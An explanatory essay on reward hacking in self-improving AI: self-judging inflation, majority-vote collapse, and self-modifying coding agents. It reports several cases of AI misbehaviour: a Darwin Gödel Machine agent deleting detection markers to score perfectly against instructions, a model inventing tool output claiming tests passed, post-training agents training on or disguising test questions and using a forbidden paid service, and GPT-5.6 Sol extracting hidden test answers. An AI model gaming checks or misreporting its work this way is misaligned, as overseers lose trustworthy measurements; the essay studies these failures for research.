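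The definition is also very strict, since a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either policy. The proofs also assume a finite number of situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start. By that standard, Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge did not cause hacking on HealthBench, where the model kept three-quarters of its peak gain, but it did if the true reward is the panel's ratings without a rubric, since overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine.

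If almost every proxy is hackable, the practical question is when to stop training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a decline is common but far from inevitable.

Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction through the interior raises both rewards. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. In the bridge example, the path turns when the list contains every fact and only commentary can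 still raise the score.

Each turn also makes the proxy rise more slowly for the same amount of movement, which gives a rule for stopping. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. The threshold is half of the maximum for θ = 30° and 87% for θ = 60°. Past that point, some true reward within θ of the proxy would get worse.

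The rule prevented a decline in every experiment. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst case and often stops training while the true reward is still rising. It fails if the real angle is larger than θ. It also requires a measure of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for anything as large as a language model.

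For a judge of self-edits, the angle θ is the hardest part to supply because it has to cover the policies that training could reach. A correlation measured on the untrained model's lists doesn't cover them. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from resource-intensive measurements of the true reward where they are available. In a loop like SEAL's, this would mean applying and testing some of the later proposers' self-edits as well as the first one's.

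## When the model judges its own work

The judges in those experiments were separate models from the one being trained. A self-improving system would more naturally have the model judge its own work, because it would then need no outside help.

The drawback is that the judge is likely to share the proposer's mistakes. Suppose the model misreads the passage about the Halden Bridge and writes that the flood destroyed the whole bridge. A judge checks the claim by rereading the passage. If an unrelated model misreads it the same way one time in ten, it will pass the false claim that often. If the judge is the same model, and its weights make this misreading likely, it might pass the claim eight times in ten.

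Training on the lists that pass makes the false claim more common in the next round. If the judge is always the latest version of the model, it may also become more likely to accept the claim. Freezing the judge prevents that change in the judge, but training still makes the claim more common.

### A hidden check on self-judging

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far self-judging can inflate a score. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K by self-play, with the same model writing and judging the answers. Each round had four steps.

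1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, each with a final number and a short explanation.
2. The same model scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer. A score of at least 0.5 was a pass.
3. The system paired answers that passed with answers to the same question that failed.
4. The model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

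Zhou then compared the model's final numbers on separate test questions with the dataset's correct answers. Those answers never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, so training could not optimise against them.

In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge–truth gap, which is the pass rate minus accuracy, was therefore about 0.74 after training.

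Much of this gap existed before training. The untrained model passed 65% of its own wrong answers, which gave a gap of 0.51. Training raised that share to about 90%. In a system that keeps every answer that passes, the share of kept answers that are correct fell from about 28% to 21%.

The pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the wrong answers became more convincing. To tell which, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score the trained model's answers to 128 questions. It passed 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. Those that passed were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control run with the same algorithm, Zhou rewarded correct final numbers instead of the judge's verdicts. The gap barely moved and accuracy rose by 3 points, which suggests that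 the judge's reward was the cause.

Two rounds involve only about 1,000 judged answers, roughly twice as many as two rounds of SEAL. A short run therefore doesn't protect against a judge that is lenient from the start.

### The largest possible gap

The gap depends on how many answers are wrong. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and m the share of correct answers that it fails. The pass rate is

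p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a)f − am.

The gap is at most 1 − a, because f is at most 1 and am can't be negative. Only wrong answers can increase the gap, and they make up 1 − a of all answers.

In the main experiment, accuracy before training was 0.209, so the limit on the gap was 0.791. The gap grew from 64% to 93% of that limit.

Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but a bound computed from the model's current accuracy must hold, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. Zhou computes it from the accuracy before training, so it could fail only if training made the model less accurate. The real finding is that the gap came close to the bound in some settings and stayed far from it in others.

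| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers that pass after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning, on a variant of GSM8K | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

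The third row shows why a small gap is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. The judge still passed more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers. The problem also occurred in larger models. With reasoning switched off, models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended with gaps between 0.53 and 0.64.

### Errors that other judges also accept

An obvious precaution is to use judges from other developers. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, and Gemma-3-12B, from Google, judge answers from the original and trained models. Neither judge had been used in training. After training, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 48% to 57% with Llama, from 76% to 92% with Gemma, and from 57% to 77% with a larger Qwen3 model of 14 billion parameters.

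A strict panel, which passes an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all pass it, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. That figure comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average was 65%. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel in the favourable run would have accepted

0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 47%.

The same calculation gives 24% for the untrained model's answers, but the panel accepted 44%. So the judges shared many errors before training began, and training then produced more answers of the kind they all accept. Of the 255 answers that newly passed all three judges, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted.

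Using the panel as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73% on 128 test questions. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%. Training against the unrelated Llama judge alone helped, but not nearly enough. It left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on a subset of the same size.

Zhou also looked for the problem without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote and judged programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and could reason at length. The hidden check ran each program against unit tests, which are small automatic tests of its output. Choosing the judge's favourite of 16 programs, instead of generating just one, raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

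This judge's verdicts were somewhat informative, since it did pass about 88% of correct programs and only 45% of wrong ones. It may have been better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling correct programs from wrong ones for the same problem, as GPT-5 was with chat responses in Landesberg's data. Alternatively, few problems may have had both correct and wrong candidate programs.

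Zhou tested an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on 30 competition mathematics problems and found a gap of 0.35 for the best of 16. This is weaker evidence because nearly a third of the answers had no readable final number.

### How far the suppressed reasoning matters

The same 4-billion-parameter model solves about 93% of these GSM8K problems when it works them out. Zhou switched reasoning off to create a model that makes many mistakes on a familiar task. Nobody would normally train it that way, so the gap of 0.74 is not an estimate of the effect of self-judging on ordinary mathematics training. The judge also had only 256 tokens (word pieces) for its whole reply, which left little room to work through a problem.

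Zhou argues that the result is relevant more widely because models have low accuracy on any task near the edge of their abilities. The programming test supports this, since accuracy was about 30% with no restriction on reasoning. But the programming and competition tests only involved selecting among existing answers. None of Zhou's experiments trained a model on problems it mostly failed while letting it reason freely. Selection can clearly inflate the gap in that situation, and training probably can too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

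Inflation also didn't always occur under the original conditions. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% throughout. The two runs without a rise still ended with gaps of 0.37 and 0.40 because the Gemma judge was lenient from the start.

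### Labels by majority vote

A model can also judge its own work by majority vote instead of scoring each answer. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the model's most common answer to each question as the label. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly the same method over longer training runs.

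Voting works because a model's correct answers tend to agree while its mistakes often differ. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. Among 32 responses, about 13 will be correct and about three will share the most common mistake, so the vote almost always gives the right label. The reward is then the same as it would be with an answer key, and training can raise accuracy on this question from 40% towards 100%.

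On another question, the model might be right 30% of the time and give one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The vote will usually pick that wrong answer, and training will make the model give it more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Training a model on its own votes can raise its accuracy above that of the original votes, which would be impossible if each question's label affected only that question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the votes of one model in the TTRL experiments were right on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% after it. The model's accuracy on single responses also ended above 66.4%.

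Their explanation is that training on any question changes the same weights. At the batch sizes they studied, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, but many can do more harm if they push the weights in the same direction.

Suppose a batch has B questions and the vote is wrong on a share ε of them. Let s_g be the typical size of the correct gradient for one question, and s_e the typical size of the part of the error that points away from the overall correct direction. Let ρ_g and ρ_e be the average alignment between questions for the correct gradients and the errors, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. The misdirection R, measured relative to the correct update, satisfies

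R² = ε(s_e/s_g)² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

For one 4-billion-parameter model, Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ_g of about 0.022 on questions where the vote was right. The following values of R assume this ρ_g, equally large errors (s_e = s_g), and wrong labels on 30% of the questions. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.47 for a batch of 16 questions and 0.21 for 256, and it keeps shrinking as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned with each other as the correct gradients are, R never falls below 0.3.

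The measured errors of majority votes were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately flipped correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed it. Rewards that favour one kind of response on every question, such as those from a learned reward model, also fell short of the correct direction.

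These measurements describe single updates. Over a whole training run, correct labels still produced more accurate votes on new problems.

### Collapse onto one answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using 16 questions per step and 32 responses to each, and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, voting roughly doubled the model's original accuracy with all three training sets. With two of them, it matched training with correct labels. With DAPO, the third and hardest set, it reached about 75% of the final performance achieved with correct labels.

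Accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, all before the model had seen the whole dataset once. When the model was trained with correct labels instead, accuracy kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The model had begun to produce almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. All 32 responses to a question earn the full reward if they agree, so always giving the same answer maximizes the reward.

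The shift can leave much of the reasoning intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model after 846 steps of training on science questions with this reward. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel but answered 0, and both responses earned the full reward.

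This also explains why voting can work well early and fail later. The early errors differ from question to question and mostly cancel, but a habit of answering 0 applies to every question, so its effects add up.

When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems from one competition, accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model quickly settled on one answer per problem. Once all the responses to a question agree, they earn equal rewards, so training no longer favors one over another. A larger dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the model's responses differ, so training keeps pushing the model toward giving the same answer to every question.

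Three changes helped on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to identify the peak.
- **Fixing the labels.** Votes taken once from the untrained model gave similar accuracy without the collapse. A universal answer then earns nothing on most questions, because the labels no longer follow the model.
- **Using easier questions.** Training only on the easiest third delayed the collapse beyond three passes over the data. The size of the majority was good enough to identify these questions, so this needed no correct labels.

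### Voting on open-ended text

Exact voting doesn't work for lists about the Halden Bridge, since no two are identical. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact matches with similarity. For each input, the model writes 64 responses, and a small separate model turns each one into a vector that represents its meaning. The method sets aside outliers, scores each remaining response by its average similarity to the others, and trains the model by DPO to prefer the most typical response to the least typical.

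The experiments covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on translation and summarisation. Most of the measures compare outputs with reference texts, which provides a real check on quality, although a good translation can score poorly if its wording differs from the reference. On the measures of shared wording, training with semantic voting improved on the original model in 32 of 33 cases, though some of the gains were tiny. Training on reversed preferences usually made the models worse than before, which suggests that an output's typicality carries information about its quality.

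Jiang and colleagues also tested ordinary self-judging, in which the model graded its own responses on a five-point scale. By the same measures, this lowered performance in 21 of the 33 cases. The results depended heavily on the model. The two larger Qwen models improved in eight cases out of ten, while Llama-8B got worse in five out of six, and its score for summarizing news articles fell from 20.7 to 0.1 out of 100. Semantic voting built its training pairs in 0.1% to 5% of the time that self-judging and a confidence-based method needed.

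### Self-judging with a rubric

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for self-judging. The judge is a frozen copy of the untrained model, and it marks each answer against the dataset's rubric for that question. The method also calculates how small changes to each token's representation would change the probability of the judge's verdict. It uses this to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict and divides the reward accordingly.

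Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science and compared several judges. A separate 30-billion-parameter model graded the final answers.

| Test | Untrained | Judged by itself | Judged by a 30-billion-parameter model | Share of the larger judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.9 | 90% |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 91% |
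| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 97% |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 97% |

A small model that judged itself achieved at least 90% of the gain it got from a judge 20 times its size. The final grader appears to be the same model as the larger judge, which would, if anything, favour the larger judge.

However, these scores measure only how well the answers satisfy the rubrics, as judged by another model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, training with such rubrics made medical answers less accurate, even with a strong judge. An example in *Grad2Reward* suggests a similar problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues present the trained model's malaria advice as accurate, but it describes chloroquine as ineffective against the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* in one place and effective against most strains of malaria in another.

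The only check of the rubric-trained models against known answers used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The new method scored 26.1%, compared with 24.7% and 25.6% for two alternatives. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so these scores provide almost no information about accuracy. The paper's mathematics results are much better, but the reward in those experiments came from a separately trained reward model, not from the model judging its own work.

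### Predicting another judge's scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can predict how a different judge will score its answers. The model writes an answer and then predicts the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 will give it for five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Part of the reward comes from GPT-5.4's scores and part from the accuracy of the predictions. A second phase trains only the predictions, using GPT-5.4's actual scores.

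Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter model given a few examples was off by only about 1.8 points on average. Training on 160 prompts reduced the error to about 1.3 points. The quality of its answers also rose, from 0.644 to 0.704 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The gains also appeared with judges other than GPT-5.4. On the same test, quality rose by 0.060 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 0.036 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.024 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On three other tests, the gains were larger with the two new judges than with GPT-5.4.

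This is good evidence that a small model can learn to predict a much larger judge's verdicts, which could save many calls to that judge. But the reward always came from GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show that a model can safely train on its own verdicts. The researchers also had no human ratings or known answers to compare with, and they ran each version only once.

### What separates the good results from the bad

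Part of the disagreement comes from how each study measured success.

| Method | Source of the reward | Main check | Result by that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Zhou) | The model's own verdict | Known answers | No improvement |
| Majority vote (Shafayat and colleagues) | Agreement between responses | Known answers | Large gains, then collapse on the hardest set |
| Semantic voting (Jiang and colleagues) | Similarity between responses | Mostly reference texts | Small to large gains in nearly all cases |
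| Self-grading (Jiang and colleagues) | The model's own grade | Mostly reference texts | Losses in most cases |
| *Grad2Reward* | A frozen copy with a supplied rubric | Another model | Gains close to those from larger judges |
| Self-evaluation elicitation | GPT-5.4 | Three other models, including GPT-5.4 | Gains with all three |

A second judge does not replace a hidden check. If Zhou had relied only on the Gemma judge, the Qwen model would have seemed to improve from about 81% correct to 93%, although its accuracy had not changed. Agreement among GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini is more reassuring because these are stronger models, but they would also agree on a false improvement if they all missed the same errors.

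The studies with known answers or reference texts still reached different results, so the choice of check can't fully explain the differences. Results also depend on how often the model is right to begin with. Zhou's largest gaps appeared at accuracies of 20% to 40%, and voting kept working for longer on easier questions. It also matters whether the errors share a pattern. Voting works while mistakes are scattered, but a judge with a fixed preference makes the same mistake on every question.

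Outside information probably helps too. The rubrics in *Grad2Reward* tell the judge what a good answer to each question should contain, so a weak model only has to recognise the listed points. Zhou's judge had to decide for itself whether an answer was right. (Zhou found that it did this far better when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one.)

Freezing the labels or the judge before training removes one way training can collapse, because changes to the model can no longer change the standard it is judged by. But freezing them does not correct any errors they already have.

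None of these experiments asked a model to judge self-edits. With SEAL's passages, a judge could check every claim in a list against the passage, and if it already reads such passages accurately, it should miss few false claims. Predicting which true statements will teach the model most is harder, because the passage doesn't contain that information. A preference for fluent lists like list A could therefore affect the judge's choices on every passage, and judges from other model families might well share that preference.

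## Self-modifying agents and benchmark scores

An agent that rewrites its own code can try each new version on programming problems that come with automatic tests, so it doesn't need a judge to guess whether a change will help. But each evaluation requires a long benchmark run, and the score can still be misleading.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and the surrounding code, which provides the model's tools, instructions and working routine. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had agents rewrite this code while the model's weights stayed fixed. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Real agents cannot produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses benchmark results instead.

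The first agent had a tool for running commands and an editor that could only overwrite whole files. The system then repeated four steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

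The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score α (the share of tasks it solves) and on n, the number of working children it already has. It is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

When neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The rule favours high scores but still allows weaker agents to be chosen.

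On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects, each child first attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. A child that solved over 40% of those 60 and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140, for a total of 200. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. Its changes included an editor that could replace part of a file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had another model pick the best. Although a model picks the attempt, the tests still measure whether it works.

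The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, one of SEAL's inner loops costs four or five cents, so a single 60-task test costs as much as 7,000 to 9,000 inner loops. The test result is still noisy, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points for an agent that solves 40% of such tasks.

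This noise probably inflated the result on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). Picking the highest of many noisy scores would tend to produce a drop for the best agent but not for the first.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with models and tasks that had played no part in the search.

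| Search that produced the agent | New condition | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |

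They conclude that the improvements generalise across models. That is convincing for the SWE-bench agent, but the Polyglot agent gained little more than a point with either Claude model. Most of its improvement therefore seems to have been specific to o3-mini, the model it used for tasks during the search.

Three simpler versions of the system help explain where the gains came from. One that always modified the latest working agent reached 23% on SWE-bench, and one that always modified the highest scorer reached 39.7%. In the third, the first agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified anything. It reached 39%, which is 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain, and cost about $10,000. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent makes better changes, can account for at most the other 11 points.

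Those 11 points depend on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that an agent with higher coding scores should also be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) identifies this as a limitation. Writing a good change and choosing which change to make both take coding skill, but in DGM a fixed prompt to another model handles the choice. A later DGM variant in the same paper also lets agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes.

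### A perfect score without the fix

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to fix a fault in the agents. When the context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in text the model wrote, the model had been imitating the log. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The maximum average score was 2.

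One agent legitimately scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting invented tool use from the model's output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check detected no problem even though the model could still invent results.

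A system that kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept the second one. That agent was applied and tested like any other, so its score was not a proxy reward in the usual sense. The score measured whether certain markers were present, which matched the real fault only as long as the agents didn't change the logging code. An agent that edits its own code can break this kind of link between score and fault, but one of SEAL's lists of implications can't.

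The agents could not see the code that performed the check, and Zhang and colleagues report that such cases were more frequent when they could. Hiding the check helped but was not enough, because part of the measurement still relied on code that the agents could change. In the main experiments, o1 received the private tests for the failed task when it proposed improvements. The researchers searched the logs and code changes for memorised answers and found none.

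### Strong agents with weak descendants

Even a benchmark score that hasn't been gamed may be a poor guide to which agent should be modified next, because it might not predict how well the agent's descendants will perform. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) calls this the metaproductivity–performance mismatch. The agent's own score is the proxy, and the later performance of its descendants is the real objective.

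Their measure of that objective borrows the biological term "clade", meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the performance one can expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all a′ in the clade of a,

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves. (This version assumes that the search can identify the best member. The general definition uses whichever member the search would select.)

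Nobody can observe this during a search, because most of the descendants don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

For example, suppose agent X solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 20, 22 and 18. Agent Y solves 24, and its children solve 30, 33 and 33. X has the better score, 50% against 40%, so DGM would favour it as a parent. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives 90/240 = 37.5% for X and 120/240 = 50% for Y, so HGM would favour Y.

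Pooling also makes partial tests useful. HGM runs one agent on one task at a time, and after each result it either tests another agent or creates a new one. It creates one whenever the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of task attempts so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and 55 after 800, when the average is roughly 15 attempts per agent. Fifteen results are weak evidence about a single agent, but a clade of ten would have about 150.

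To pick a parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its estimated CMP and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider for clades with few results, which gives them a chance of being picked, and it narrows as the budget runs out. HGM chooses which agent to test next with a similar draw based on each agent's own results. Better agents therefore get more tests and count for more in the pooled average, which brings that average closer to the maximum in the definition of CMP.

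Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every modification uses the same amount of it. The proof does not establish how close the pooled estimate comes to the true value. For a new agent with no children, the estimate is the agent's own pass rate, so HGM begins with the same proxy as DGM and improves on it only as descendants appear.

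To check the estimates, the researchers went back over finished searches and compared the score that guided the search for each agent with the best result among that agent's descendants. HGM's estimate includes descendants' results, so they excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant. They compared HGM with DGM and with SICA, an earlier system that always modifies the best agent so far.

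| Score that guides the search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM: agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM: pooled clade results | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. An agent's own score correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with its descendants' best result. Landesberg's weaker judges did about as well at rating chat responses. So a test that costs hundreds of dollars can measure the current agent very well and still be no better than a weak judge for choosing a parent.

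HGM's estimate did better in every column, though its unweighted lead on SWE-bench was small. The comparison is weakened because each method's correlation comes from its own search, with different agents and different amounts of testing. Computing both kinds of estimate for the agents in a single search would be more informative. The best descendant's result is also the highest of several noisy scores, so a clade with more members has more chances of a score that is high by luck.

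The researchers then gave each method the same first agent and 800 task attempts.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck, although it also led on Polyglot. The reductions in running time are much larger, but they aren't direct evidence for the CMP estimate. All the methods had the same number of attempts, and HGM saves time by starting a new job as soon as a processor is free, while the others leave processors idle until a whole batch finishes. The pooled estimate helps indirectly, since it lets the search continue without waiting for any one agent's full score. This schedule also makes new agents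 look better than they are until they have about 50 results, because easy tasks tend to finish first.

In a larger run, HGM used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and spread 8,000 attempts, enough for only 16 complete runs of the benchmark, over as many as 220 agents. The best agent solved 61.4% of the tasks, up from 53.2%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level agent design, because the best human-designed agent with the same model scored 39.6% on those tasks. The difference is one task out of 207, so "human-level" is a fair description, at least for this benchmark.

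### Agents that train other models

DGM and HGM leave the model's weights unchanged. PostTrainBench, a benchmark by Rank and colleagues, tests whether agents can update a model's weights through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and 10 hours on one H100, and must raise the model's score by any method. This isn't strictly self-improvement, since the agent trains a different and much smaller model, but an agent that did it well could presumably help train its successor.

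Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the testing code or submit a different model. A language-model judge checks the agent's code and data for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. The resource-intensive test therefore supplies the reward while the judge checks for cheating, which reverses their usual roles.

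In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for their developers' post-trained versions. Part of this gain over the base models has little to do with knowledge or skill, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. On narrow targets, agents sometimes beat the developers. One trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, against 67% for Google's version, which Google had to train for many other tasks as well. These scores are already dated. *TrainExplorer* (2026) applies the same protocol to newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems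 that have since improved on the benchmark by adding structure to how the agent works.

In an extended round of testing, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data) across five of the agents. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Others copied questions into data they labelled as synthetic, or studied which questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match. One agent renamed functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Outside the contamination cases, one agent gave up on training and submitted a model that the developer had already post-trained. Another used a paid service to generate data several hours after noting that the rules forbade it. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

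An agent may use test questions by accident. The function-calling benchmark stores its test questions under the label "train", and one agent repeatedly used them. Intent makes no difference to a search that selects on scores, because using the test questions raises the score either way.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit the test. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. As they acknowledge, the judge can also miss exploits or flag honest runs, so an agent with no flags may have been honest or just harder to catch.

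### How to score a cheating attempt

Giving a flagged run the untrained model's score treats cheating as failure, which seems natural. Other rules are possible, and the choice of rule can largely determine the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, and some take people a whole day.

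METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent code. In some attempts it extracted information about hidden tests, and in one it found source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how these attempts were treated.

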